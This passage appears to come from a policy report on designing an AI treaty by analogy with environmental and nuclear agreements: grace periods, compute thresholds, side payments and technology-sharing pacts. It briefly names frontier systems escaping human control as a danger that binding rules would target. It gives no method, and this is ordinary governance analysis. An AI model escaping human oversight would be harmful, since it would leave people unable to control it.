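The Kyoto Protocol went further than the Montreal Protocol by setting no emission targets for developing countries. In Berlin in 1995, the parties to the climate convention had agreed that the next round of talks would add no new commitments for developing countries. This followed from the principle that developed countries should take the lead.

On 25 July 1997, less than five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It opposed any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set emissions limits for developed countries unless developing countries also accepted specific limits in the same period. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate for approval. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, citing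 its exemption of countries such as China and India and its cost to the United States.

It is hard to know whether the exemption caused the refusal or was a convenient justification for it. The resolution's second condition could have blocked even a treaty that covered developing countries. A Montreal-style ten-year delay might not have satisfied the senators either, because they wanted developing countries to accept limits in the same period, though they left room for weaker targets.

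Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol but later withdrew. When its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced the decision in December 2011, he said that staying in would cost $14 billion and complained that the protocol did not cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China. China's exemption therefore gave Canada, which was going to miss its target, a reason for leaving that it could defend publicly.

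All 36 countries that took part fully in Kyoto's first commitment period, 2008–12, met their obligations, although nine did so only by paying for emission cuts elsewhere. But this is weak evidence that the treaty caused them to cut emissions. The largest reductions were in former Eastern Bloc countries, whose industries had collapsed in the early 1990s, before countries negotiated the targets. The 2008 financial crisis also reduced emissions just as the commitment period began. The perfect compliance rate excludes the United States and Canada, which would have had to make large cuts.

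Emissions fell in the 36 countries, but Kyoto could not stop the global total from rising. Global emissions were 32 percent higher in 2010 than in 1990, so all of the net growth came from countries without a working limit. China accounted for much of it and became the largest emitter during this period. In 1997, negotiators could reasonably regard China as a poor country with low emissions per person, but within about ten years that was no longer a good reason to leave its total emissions unlimited.

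Governments agreed on a second round of Kyoto targets for 2013–20, but it covered only 37 countries. Japan, New Zealand and Russia did not take on new targets. The amendment that set the targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered.

### A delay ends without another negotiation

The two treaties differ mainly in what happens if governments reach no further agreement. Under the Montreal Protocol, the delay ends on a known date, after which the late mover must comply. Kyoto's exemption continued until developing countries accepted new obligations, which any of them could refuse.

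Suppose developed countries produce 80 units of pollution a year and developing countries produce 20. Developed countries phase out their pollution over the first ten years. Developing countries' pollution doubles every ten years until a limit applies to them. If the limit is delayed by ten years, they phase out their pollution over the following ten.

| | Total with a ten-year delay | Total with a permanent exemption |
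|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 |
| After 10 years | 40 | 40 |
| After 20 years | 0 | 80 |
| After 30 years | 0 | 160 |

The arrangements look identical for the first ten years. After 30 years, pollution under the exemption is higher than it was before the treaty, even though developed countries have stopped polluting.

A firm end date also changes what businesses do in the meantime. An Indian company planning a refrigerator factory in 1998 knew that it could not use CFCs there after 2010, so it had a reason to choose another technology. An exemption without an end date can create opposition to its own removal. A Chinese company planning a coal-fired power station in 1998 had no such date, and once it had built the station, its owners and workers had a reason to oppose a limit.

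Industries in the leading countries also find a delay for late movers easier to accept because their foreign competitors lose their cost advantage on a fixed date, an assurance the Kyoto Protocol did not provide.

### Thresholds instead of lists of countries

An AI treaty that reused the country lists from environmental treaties would give extra time to the wrong countries. The Montreal Protocol still treats China as a developing country, and the Kyoto Protocol gave it no emissions target, but only the United States is ahead of China in AI. The lists would also put India and the United Arab Emirates in the same category as Fiji.

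Cai and Guan (2026) argue in *The Differentiated Global South* that developing countries differ too much in AI to form a single group. India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want their own technology and rules, whereas small island states mostly rely on frameworks from elsewhere. Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6 percent of the number in the United States. A rule that suited the Gulf states might be irrelevant to most of Africa.

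Compute thresholds avoid this problem by distinguishing between activities rather than countries. A rule for training runs above 10^26 FLOP would apply equally to a company in California, Shenzhen or Lagos. In practice it would bind very few countries at first, but it would extend to any country where a large enough model was trained. The ozone treaty's ceiling of 0.3 kilograms also depends partly on activity, but it limits consumption per person. A per-person limit would make no sense for AI, because the danger of a training run doesn't depend on the population of the country where it takes place.

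A proposal from the ICT4Peace Foundation, a Geneva organisation that works on technology and security, shows how a threshold could fit into a treaty. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, divides AI governance into three layers:

- **Binding rules** would cover only two dangers: frontier systems escaping human control, and people using advanced AI to cause biological, cyber or military harm.
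- **Voluntary technical cooperation** would include shared testing methods and common formats for reporting incidents.
- **National discretion** would cover everything else, including data policy, industrial strategy and the everyday use of AI.

Stauffacher's proposed binding rules would apply to systems trained with roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP that also show capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. That compute range is ten to a hundred times the European Union's threshold of 10^25. A UN scientific panel would review the threshold on a fixed schedule to keep up with better algorithms. Stauffacher also wants the treaty to promise poorer countries access to AI, in a bargain similar to the one between states with and without nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

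The model for this design is banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed to require extra capital and closer supervision for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system, and left other banks to national regulators. They identified these banks partly by size and partly by judging their complexity, their ties to other banks, and how easily other banks could replace them.

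Stauffacher argues that no country loses much by agreeing to avoid outcomes that would endanger everyone's development. This is persuasive if a rule forbids only the catastrophe itself. But a useful treaty would also have to restrict activities that might lead to one, and governments disagree about which activities those are. A late mover could accept the aim and still object to the cost of the required tests and safeguards, or suspect that the leading countries had exaggerated the danger.

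The high threshold makes the treaty easier for late movers to join. India could train more than 2,000 models of 7 billion parameters, at about 4 × 10^22 FLOP each, before their combined compute reached 10^26 FLOP. The binding rules would have no immediate effect on most countries. This makes the treaty attractive to their governments, but it also means that their signing is little evidence of what they would do later.

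### A ten-year delay when the gap is measured in months

The ozone treaty's ten-year grace period gave manufacturers time to develop substitutes and owners time to wear out old equipment. Frontier AI has no obvious substitute that offers the same benefits without the danger. A late mover would mainly use the extra time to catch up, which the leader would fear.

China is roughly seven to nine months behind the United States. Suppose a treaty stops the leader at its current level, and late movers can continue at the leader's former pace until their grace period ends. The table shows where two of them would finish:

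| Grace period | A country 8 months behind | A country 24 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months behind | 24 months behind |
| 8 months | Level | 16 months behind |
| 12 months | 4 months ahead | 12 months behind |
| 10 years | More than 9 years ahead | 8 years ahead |

Late movers might slow down without a leader to copy, but even at a quarter of the leader's former pace, a country that started eight months behind would finish a ten-year grace period 22 months ahead. No leading country would have a reason to accept this, and the Senate's 1997 vote suggests that the United States would reject a grace period for China. The grace period would also defeat the treaty's purpose, because late movers would still build the most dangerous systems.

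Shorter grace periods would be more reasonable but very hard to set. An eight-month delay would suit China but barely help India. Governments would argue about the size of each country's gap, and different tests give different estimates. The gaps would also have changed by the time enough countries had ratified the treaty.

Extra time makes more sense for administrative duties than for the limit on training runs. Cai and Guan recommend phased governance for countries with little capacity. A country with few AI specialists might get several years to set up a regulator or write a licensing law, but would agree from the first day not to host forbidden training runs. The delay would help countries that lack staff and money without allowing anyone to build a more dangerous system.

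### When a late mover reaches the threshold

A compute threshold works like a grace period that ends when a country reaches a certain level of activity rather than on a fixed date. It shares the main advantage of the Montreal Protocol's delay, which is that the obligation begins without another negotiation. The exemption may last anywhere from a few months to decades, depending on how quickly the country progresses.

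If the treaty requires tests and safeguards above the threshold, a late mover that reaches it has to do what the leaders already do. This may even cost it less than it cost them, since it can use methods that others have developed. If the treaty forbids training above the threshold, the late mover has to stop at a level that the leaders may have passed before the treaty existed. Its government would probably resent this, much as Japan's resented the limits on its battleships. It could have joined before the limit constrained it, and could give notice of withdrawal as its developers approached the limit.

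Part of Stauffacher's definition could also exempt late movers. It covers systems with capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. Read literally, it would not apply to a late mover that matched a leader's model from the year before, even though the late mover's model could be just as dangerous. A treaty would need a test of danger that stays fixed as the frontier advances, such as whether a model can substantially help someone make a biological weapon.

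Covering only systems that meet both the compute and capability thresholds creates another gap, because late movers often need less compute than the pioneers did. If better methods halved the compute needed each year, a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would take less than 10^25 in four years. A late mover could then build an equally dangerous system without reaching the compute threshold. The scientific panel could lower that threshold, but each reduction would bring in more countries that had joined expecting to be exempt. It would be safer to cover any system that meets either threshold, although governments would then have to check the capabilities of many smaller models.

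Open-weight models would create a problem at the same point. Stauffacher wants governments to fund them as a public good and mentions the Chinese and Swiss models that other countries can already adapt. That works well below the threshold, but above it developers would have to prevent dangerous misuse, which they can hardly do once the weights are public. A country that had built its AI industry on open models would therefore have to change its approach just as it reached the frontier.

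A treaty could reduce the shock by introducing duties in steps. States might have to report training runs above 10^24 FLOP, accept inspections above 10^25, and follow the full safety rules above 10^26. Similarly, developing countries under the Montreal Protocol report their production and consumption every year, and did so before their own cuts began. Other parties would see from regular reports that a late mover was approaching the 10^26 threshold, and inspectors would already know its data centres by the time it crossed.

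## What did payments achieve in environmental treaties?

China and India joined the ozone treaty only after richer parties offered them money as well as extra time. Such payments have worked well when someone could calculate the cost of restraint and pay roughly that amount, but they were wasteful when a carbon market set the price. Climate finance has disappointed because governments promised large sums without agreeing on who owed how much or what results the money was for.

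### When a payment changes the outcome

A side payment can win over a reluctant state only if other states gain more from its restraint than it loses. Suppose there are two states, a rich one and a late mover. The rich state's restraint costs it 6 units and brings it 10 and the late mover 3. The late mover's restraint costs it 8 and brings it 3 and the rich state 9.

| | Rich state | Late mover | Total |
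|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rich state restrains itself | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Both do, with no payment | 13 | −2 | 11 |
| Both do, and the rich state pays 7 | 6 | 5 | 11 |

The late mover gets 3 by staying out and would lose 2 by joining, so it needs a payment of at least 5 to join. The rich state gains 9 from the late mover's restraint, so it can pay up to 9 without losing. Any payment between 5 and 9 leaves both better off. If restraint cost the late mover 15 instead of 8, it would need at least 12, and no deal would be possible because the rich state gains only 9.

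The late mover can ask for so much because it benefits from the rich state's restraint whether or not it joins. If the rich state could credibly threaten to resume the activity, a payment of 2 would be enough. But the rich state would lose 4 by carrying out the threat, so the late mover has little reason to believe it.

Each side also has to trust the other. A late mover that closes its factories before it receives any money may never be paid, while a rich state that pays in advance may find the factories running again a year later. Paying in instalments, each after an inspection, limits what either can lose.

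When there are several donors, each would prefer the others to pay. In the earlier example with 100 countries, where acting costs a country 4.5 and brings 1 to every country, the treaty stops at five members. A sixth country would lose 3.5 by joining, but its restraint would bring the existing members 5 in total. They could cover its loss by paying 0.7 each and still come out ahead. But each of the five would then do better by leaving, since it would get 5 as an outsider and 0.8 as a paying member. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco concluded in a 1993 paper that payments can enlarge a coalition if at least some countries commit to staying.

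The prospect of payment can also lead a country to hold out for an offer when it might otherwise have joined for free, as Michael Hoel and Kerstin Schneider showed in 1997.

### The fur seal convention of 1911

One of the earliest environmental treaties to rely on payments dealt with the fur seals of the North Pacific. The seals breed on a few islands, which then belonged to the United States, Russia and Japan. They spend much of the year in the open sea, where Canadian and Japanese crews hunted them. This was wasteful, because many of the seals they shot sank before anyone could recover them, and many others were nursing females whose pups then starved. Hunters on the islands could pick out young males that the herd could spare. If hunting at sea stopped, there would eventually be more skins for everyone.

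In July 1911, the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, which acted for Canada, agreed to ban their citizens and ships from hunting seals at sea north of the thirtieth parallel, under Article I of the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*. In return, the countries that owned the islands where the seals bred shared their catch. Article X, in the text published by the US Marine Mammal Commission, gave Canada and Japan 15 percent each of the skins taken on the American islands. Russia promised them the same shares of its catch, and Japan gave 10 percent of its smaller catch to each of the other three countries.

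The negotiators also planned for the years the herd would need to recover, when a share of the catch would be worth little. The United States paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each in advance, which it would recoup from their later shares of skins. It also guaranteed each of them at least 1,000 skins a year, or $10,000 in any year when it stopped all hunting on its islands. Congress stopped commercial hunting there for five years from 1912.

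The American herd fell from perhaps two million or more in 1867 to around 200,000 by the time of the treaty, then recovered to well over a million by 1940. Japan withdrew in 1941, complaining that the seals ate too many fish. The same countries made a similar agreement in 1957, with the Soviet Union in Russia's place and Canada signing for itself. That agreement expired in October 1984, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals* (1957).

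The circumstances were unusually favourable. Only four states mattered, and Canada and Japan gave up fairly little because hunting at sea had become less profitable as the seals grew scarce. The payment also came out of the gains from restraint, so everyone's share grew with the herd, and a country that went back to hunting at sea would have reduced its own income.

### What India and China demanded

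At a London conference in March 1989, India's environment minister, Z. A. Ansari, called the 1987 ozone treaty's promises of help to developing countries "delightfully vague" and refused to join. He wanted a global fund to pay for new technology. He said this would not be charity, because developed countries already accepted at home that polluters should pay. China supported India and asked for the technology free of charge.

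India made only about 7,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1989, a very small share of world production, but it could make 15,000, and its refrigerator industry was growing. European negotiators worried when they read that an Indian firm had won a contract to build a CFC factory in Iraq. India's delegates replied that the contract showed how urgent an agreement was. The Europeans took the reply as a threat, although the delegates had known nothing about the contract.

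In June 1989 the Indian government estimated that it would need $2 billion: $1.2 billion to redesign factories and make substitutes, and $800 million to run them for ten years. A tentative study for the UN suggested that the cost for all developing countries could be at least $2 billion. Western governments accepted the need for a fund once they had estimates, but they resisted any suggestion that they were paying compensation because they feared that developing countries would ask for the same in later agreements, especially on climate change. Under the final text, the fund is therefore without prejudice to arrangements on other environmental issues.

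The parties created the fund at their London meeting in June 1990. It would have up to $240 million in its first three years, a quarter of it from the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990). A third of the total depended on China and India joining the treaty. Both announced at the meeting that they would move to join. China became a party in 1991 and India in 1992. India's new environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (1990), that India had no objection to the compromise on phase-out dates. The dispute had been about technology and how to finance it.

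### How the Multilateral Fund works

The Multilateral Fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of complying with the ozone treaty, meaning the costs that a country would not have had without the treaty. Suppose a refrigerator maker was about to buy a $400,000 machine that uses CFCs, and a CFC-free machine costs $700,000, so the incremental cost of the equipment is $300,000. If the new chemicals also add $100,000 to running costs over the first two years, and the new process saves $40,000 in materials, the grant would be $360,000.

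The fund also limits how much it will pay for each kilogram of CFCs avoided, and for household refrigerators the limit was $13.76. If the factory in the example had used 30,000 kilograms a year, its grant would be $12 per kilogram, so it would qualify. The fund counts patent and royalty fees as incremental costs too, according to IGSD (2014), an environmental law institute in Washington. That matters to late movers, who often have to license the substitutes from companies in donor countries.

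A fund that pays factories to stop using a chemical could tempt owners to build more factories that use it. The committee in charge therefore decided not to pay to convert any equipment installed after 25 July 1995.

That committee has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones. If they cannot agree, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can outvote the other. At the International Monetary Fund, by contrast, the countries that contribute most have most of the votes. Equal voting was easier for the ozone donors to accept because they expected at that stage that all countries would contribute, though in the end only developed countries had to.

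### What the fund cost and what it bought

The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts total pledges from 1991 to 2025 at $5.14 billion, of which the fund had approved $4.49 billion for spending and paid out $3.90 billion. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. The pledges average about $147 million a year, which is very little for changing several industries worldwide. India's opening estimate for itself alone was $2 billion, more than two-fifths of what the fund has approved for all these countries. States asking for compensation have an incentive to overstate their costs, and the incremental-cost rule gave the committee a way to check them.

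The parties agree on a new budget every three years, after a technical panel estimates what developing countries need. The figures below come from the Multilateral Fund and, for the latest period, the Ozone Secretariat.

| Period | Agreed budget ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 1991–93 | 160 (before China and India joined) |
| 1994–96 | 510 |
| 2009–11 | 490 |
| 2021–23 | 540 |
| 2024–26 | 965 |
| 2027–29 | 695 |

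The latest budget, which the parties settled in Kigali in November 2026, totals $695 million. Only $360 million of that is new contributions, and the other $335 million is unspent money from earlier years. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the panel had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, so the budget is little more than half the lower figure. The Secretariat says the package will ensure adequate support, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought it did not reflect real needs. The large carryover suggests that slow spending is part of the problem.

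Donors have sometimes paid late. Down To Earth's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* reported that France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands were behind on their contributions for 1991 and 1992. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VIII* recorded that 22 percent of the contributions for 1991–96 were outstanding. Most of that was for 1996 and likely to arrive soon, but about 12 percent of the money due for 1991–95 was also unpaid. More recently, the pandemic delayed negotiations, and the parties did not agree on the budget for 2021–23 until July 2022, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental talks. None of these delays broke the agreement.

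The fund credits its projects with phasing out 510,094 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by how much ozone each destroys. That works out to about $9 of approved funding per kilogram. The fund also claims to have avoided greenhouse gas emissions for $0.07 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, but that figure is less reliable. It appears to rest on an estimate of 51.1 billion tonnes avoided between 1995 and 2021, whereas the fund elsewhere gives 2.2 billion tonnes for the chemicals it phased out. The smaller number would put the cost at about $1.60 per tonne, which is still cheap.

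These calculations attribute the whole phase-out to the fund. Some factories would have switched anyway as CFCs disappeared from world markets, and governments had reasons to join besides the money. Gandhi said after the London meeting that India could not have stayed out for long, and that it might have had to sign some years later without any concessions. The treaty's restrictions on trade with outsiders were a large part of why India could not stay out.

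Studies of China nevertheless give the fund much of the credit. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, found that it played a key role in persuading the government to ratify and comply with the treaty. They also mention China's wish to appear responsible and its environmental agency's interest in gaining more authority. Down To Earth's *The road ahead* calls the fund pivotal in securing ratification by developing countries, and lists China as the largest recipient of the first $570 million, followed by India. Tieszen (2010), in *The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund*, judges the fund an environmental and economic success. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, also credits the fund and the rules on technology transfer, but warns against expecting the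 same approach to work elsewhere.

The fund often paid for results. In 1999 it agreed to give China $150 million over ten years to close its CFC factories, in yearly instalments that depended on verified cuts in production. China closed the factories, but other producers later made CFC-11 illegally. Inspectors can confirm that a known factory has closed without knowing whether someone has opened another.

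### Paying factories to burn HFC-23

The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism also paid for results, but with much worse consequences. It let developed countries meet part of their emission targets by paying for cuts in developing countries. A project earned one credit per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, or the equivalent in other gases, and could sell its credits at the market price.

Some of the most profitable projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the rules at the time, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Factories could burn the gas for well under €1 per credit, but credits often sold for €10 or more.

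Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of the refrigerant HCFC-22 a year and 3 percent as much HFC-23, or 300 tonnes, as waste. The owner earns about 3.5 million credits by burning the waste, worth €35 million at €10 each. If the refrigerant sells for €1,500 a tonne, it brings in only €15 million. The owner therefore has a reason to make more waste. Running the factory carelessly enough to raise the waste from 2 to 3 percent would bring in another €11.7 million a year.

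The mechanism's administrators foresaw some of this. They gave credits only to existing factories, and capped both the output and the rate of waste that could earn credits. But the caps were too generous. The researcher Lambert Schneider found in 2011 that some factories had produced less waste gas in periods when they could not earn credits for it. The credits also worked against the ozone treaty, under which countries were supposed to phase out HCFC-22.

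Michael Wara, an American legal scholar, estimated in 2007 that the HFC-23 credits would cost buyers about €4.7 billion, while capturing and burning the gas would cost less than €100 million. A fund that paid only incremental costs could have achieved the same reduction for about a fiftieth of the price. The European Union, the main buyer, stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

At their November 2026 meeting, the parties to the ozone treaty discussed a continuing gap between the HFC-23 emissions that countries report and the larger amounts that scientists infer from atmospheric data. They asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily.

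### The climate finance promises

Developed countries promised in 2009 to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries deal with climate change. The target was nearly 700 times the Multilateral Fund's average yearly pledges. They mobilised about $83 billion in 2020, according to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They first passed $100 billion in 2022, two years late, and stayed above it in 2023 and 2024.

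Governments had never agreed exactly what would count toward the total. It includes loans that recipients must repay and private investment that public money helped attract. fundsforNGOs (2026), a news service for charities, reports that private finance came to $30.5 billion in 2024. About a quarter of the total in 2023 and 2024 went to adaptation, such as flood protection, rather than to cutting emissions.

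At the 2024 climate conference in Baku, countries set a new goal of providing developing countries with at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. They also called for $1.3 trillion a year from all public and private sources, which is closer to what developing countries had asked for. India's delegate objected just after the chair declared the decision adopted. No formula divides the $300 billion among donors, so each can argue that others should pay more. Governments can also withdraw pledges. In early 2025, the United States cancelled $4 billion it had promised to the Green Climate Fund, one of the main channels for this money.

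Most climate finance was not payment for accepting a limit, so it provides little evidence on whether payments can persuade countries to accept one. It does show how a broken promise weakens later offers. During the talks that led to the 2016 agreement on hydrofluorocarbons, the Indian analyst Arunabha Ghosh argued that India should negotiate under the ozone treaty because it was more likely to get money there. According to NRDC's *Mixed Signals and Missed Opportunities as India Puts the Brakes*, he said the climate convention had "failed to deliver any significant funds".

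The two problems also differ greatly in size. The ozone fund could pay most of the extra cost because CFCs were a small part of each economy. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the fund has approved $174.5 million for plans in 91 countries for the first stage of cutting hydrofluorocarbons. That averages less than $2 million per country, far less than the cost of replacing a country's coal power stations.

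### Could cash compensate a state for giving up frontier AI?

The successful payments covered costs that could be calculated. Some costs of restraint in AI are just as easy to calculate. Chips and data centres have market prices, so a fund could buy equipment that a treaty had made useless, much as the ozone fund paid China to close factories. It could also pay for inspections or a regulator's staff.

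The greater loss, of the income and power that frontier AI would bring a state, has no such price. A refrigerator maker that gave up CFCs could still sell refrigerators, but frontier AI has no safe substitute that would bring a state as much of either. In the earlier model of a race, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning needed a concession worth 8 percent of the value of cooperation. If its government valued cooperation at $5 trillion, the concession would be $400 billion, about 90 times what the Multilateral Fund has ever approved. The government might also name a much higher figure, which nobody could disprove.

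A late mover that is far behind would need a smaller payment. Suppose a country with a $4 trillion economy expects its own frontier models to add 1 percent to national income. Replacing that would take $40 billion a year. But most of the loss would disappear if the country could buy equally good AI services from abroad, so offering access might cost donors much less than paying cash.

A fund for AI would have the advantage of involving few states. Very few countries are close to training frontier models, so the fund would not have to satisfy a hundred governments with competing claims, as climate finance does. The fur seal convention needed four states, and the holdouts that most worried the ozone negotiators were China and India. However, the most important countries in AI are rich and powerful. The United States already leads, and no obvious donor could pay it to stop. American taxpayers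 might accept paying China to close a refrigerant factory, but paying it to stay behind in AI would help fund a military rival.

Payments could also attract new claimants. A government with no serious plan to train a frontier model might announce one to be paid for cancelling it. A cutoff date like the ozone fund's would help with data centres, since inspectors can establish when they were built. It would do little about plans, which a government can announce without building anything.

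Payment on results would be harder to arrange for AI than it was for factories. An inspector could confirm that a data centre was switched off or that its chips were in storage, and the donor could release the money in instalments. But the donor wants to prevent dangerous training runs anywhere in the country, including at sites the inspector doesn't know about. If the country secretly trained a much stronger AI system, withholding the next instalment would come too late, and the country might no longer need the money.

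Payments are more promising for states that have little frontier AI to give up. Paying them to inspect data centres and refuse forbidden training runs would be cheap, and donors could check much of the work. These payments would reduce leakage, but they would not determine whether the leading states restrain themselves.

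## Can access to technology buy restraint?

Governments that are behind in AI have asked for technology more often than for cash. A leading state could offer them models, chips or know-how if they promise not to pursue the most dangerous research. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every state has joined, contains a similar bargain. That bargain seems to have helped with states that could do without a nuclear bomb, but it failed with a few that badly wanted one. In AI, it looks more promising for countries well behind the frontier than for China, which would have to accept second place.

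### A race in which the leader shares its discoveries

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race between two states, a leader and a laggard, to reach "transformative AI", a breakthrough that would give the first to reach it a lasting advantage. Nobody knows how many discoveries it will take. The smaller discoveries along the way, which the paper calls "basic AI", are useful in themselves.

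The race runs in periods, each with four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. A discovery at the frontier may turn out to be transformative AI. The race then ends, and from then on the winner gains and the loser suffers in every period.
4. If the race continues, the state in front may give the other some of its discoveries.

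A basic discovery produces value in every later period. The leader gets all of that value if it alone has the discovery, and each side gets half if both have it.

Under the pact that Stafford and Trager propose, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final, transformative discovery for itself. If either state breaks the pact, both return to racing permanently.

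Both states can gain if the laggard gives up its own research in exchange for access to the leader's technology. The leader is certain to finish first, and the laggard gets a stream of technology without paying for research. Accidents are also less frequent, because only the leader experiments and it shares only what it has already tested.

The pact restrains only the laggard, while the leader continues towards transformative AI. In the model, that breakthrough harms the loser of the race but cannot escape everyone's control. A treaty meant to prevent AI that could escape control would also have to restrain the leader. Sharing technology could still help persuade the states behind the leader to join.

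### Why cash can fail where sharing works

Suppose the leader paid the laggard to stay out of the race but shared no technology. The leader would keep making discoveries while the laggard made none, so the gap would widen. Eventually the laggard would be so far behind that it would not race even without the money, and the leader could stop paying.

Suppose the payments end once the lead reaches five discoveries. At a lead of four, the laggard knows the next discovery will end them, so it prefers to start racing while it still has a chance. The leader foresees this, so at a lead of three it sees little point in paying for restraint that is about to end. The same reasoning applies at two and at one, so the deal is never made. One large payment in advance would not solve the problem, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

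Sharing avoids this problem by keeping the gap between the leader and the laggard constant. After ten years, the laggard could still return to the race with the same prospects it had at the start, and this threat gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

Cash can work if discoveries come slowly, because the payments may then last long enough for the laggard to accept them even though they will end. In some cases, Stafford and Trager find that only cash works. Sharing technology works better when basic discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is a long way off. Basic discoveries in AI clearly do come quickly, but many forecasters doubt that transformative AI is a long way off.

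A leader could also let the laggard use its models through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model running on the developer's computers without seeing how it works. The paper mentions API access alongside cash as a form of compensation, and it may have a similar weakness. The laggard gets a useful service but learns little about building one, so the knowledge gap can widen until the leader no longer needs to keep its promise.

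### Why the gap can be too small or too large

In some versions of the model, the further ahead the leader is, the easier a race is to avoid. In others, a pact is possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, which the paper calls the Goldilocks effect.

One of its numerical examples makes the following assumptions:

- Research has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery in each period, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10 percent chance of being transformative AI.
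- Accidents cost each state an average of 0.25 per period for every state that does research.
- A basic discovery is worth 0.9 per period. Winning the race is worth 1 per period, and losing it costs 4.
- A payoff in the next period counts for 95 percent as much as one today.

| Leader's lead | Would the laggard keep the pact? | Would the leader? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | No | Yes | Race |
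| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes | Pact |
| 3 or more | Yes | No | Race |

A laggard that is only one discovery behind has a good chance of winning and will not give up that chance. A laggard further behind would rather receive discoveries than make its own, but without a pact it would still do research, even with no hope of winning. A 40 percent chance of a discovery worth 0.45 in every later period is worth about 3.4 today, and the laggard loses only 1.25 from the research and the extra accidents.

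The leader, by contrast, shares when the race is close because it is afraid of losing. Once it is far enough ahead, that fear fades. It can then gain 0.45 per period by keeping one more discovery to itself, while it would lose only 0.25 per period to accidents from the laggard's research.

The value of basic AI determines whether the Goldilocks effect occurs. If that value is low, a distant laggard may give up, or the leader may keep sharing technology just to avoid the laggard's accidents. If it is too high, a pact is impossible whatever the gap between leader and laggard.

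Higher stakes can make this pact easier to reach. If losing lowers its payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the leader in the example will not share at any gap, because it doesn't fear the race enough. In the earlier race model, a more valuable victory made the leader less willing to sign because signing meant giving up the chance to win, whereas this pact guarantees that the leader wins.

Nobody can convert China's lag of seven to nine months into a number of discoveries. But the model suggests that an AI bargain could fail either because China is too close to the leader to accept second place or because a country several years behind is too weak to hold the leader to its promises.

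The model also leaves out a good deal. It has only two states, which agree on the odds, cannot sabotage or attack each other, and cannot choose to slow down to be safer. In the model, sharing technology causes no new accidents, which is doubtful for AI because an AI system that was safe in one country's hands could be dangerous in another's.

### When one side cannot check on the other

In the basic model, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager also tried two versions in which one side is blind.

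In one scenario, the laggard can do research in secret. It cannot make much use of its discoveries without revealing that it cheated, and an accident would also expose it. The pact still holds in some cases, for example if transformative AI is far off or accidents are very harmful, because secret research isn't worth the expense and risk. In other cases the laggard would cheat, and the leader expects this and never agrees to share.

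In the other version, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader has to hand over one discovery on a fixed schedule, say every five periods. After a run of bad luck, the leader may have nothing left that the laggard lacks. The laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating, so the pact may collapse even though neither side cheated. The pact can still be worth agreeing to if discoveries are neither too rare nor too frequent, their value is moderate, and each is unlikely to be the transformative one.

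These results prove only that a pact is possible without perfect monitoring. They hold for some values of the model's parameters, and nobody knows which values describe AI. The paper argues that large-scale cheating would probably show up in hiring and equipment purchases. That is plausible for a huge training run, but a distillation project like the one in Shanghai would be much harder to notice.

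### The nuclear bargain

The best-known attempt to trade technology for restraint is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970. It recognised the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers. These five promised not to help other states get nuclear weapons and to negotiate towards disarmament. The other parties promised not to acquire such weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. Under Article IV, all parties have a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

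The United States and the Soviet Union had not planned to offer civilian nuclear technology. By the end of 1966 they had agreed on a treaty that would only stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Many other governments objected to a permanent division between states that had the bomb and states that did not. In 1958, American intelligence had judged some of their countries capable of building one within ten years. The superpowers began revising the text in 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968 with a promise of civilian technology.

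Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in this history. Several countries were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers, while most were far enough away to find help with nuclear energy a good offer. The scholar Dane Swango disputes that the treaty traded technology for restraint. He argues that the United States had not committed to helping states that renounced the bomb and was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. But he also reports that many states said they could not join such an unequal system without something in return. The promise of help may therefore have been necessary to win them over, whatever the United States intended to deliver.

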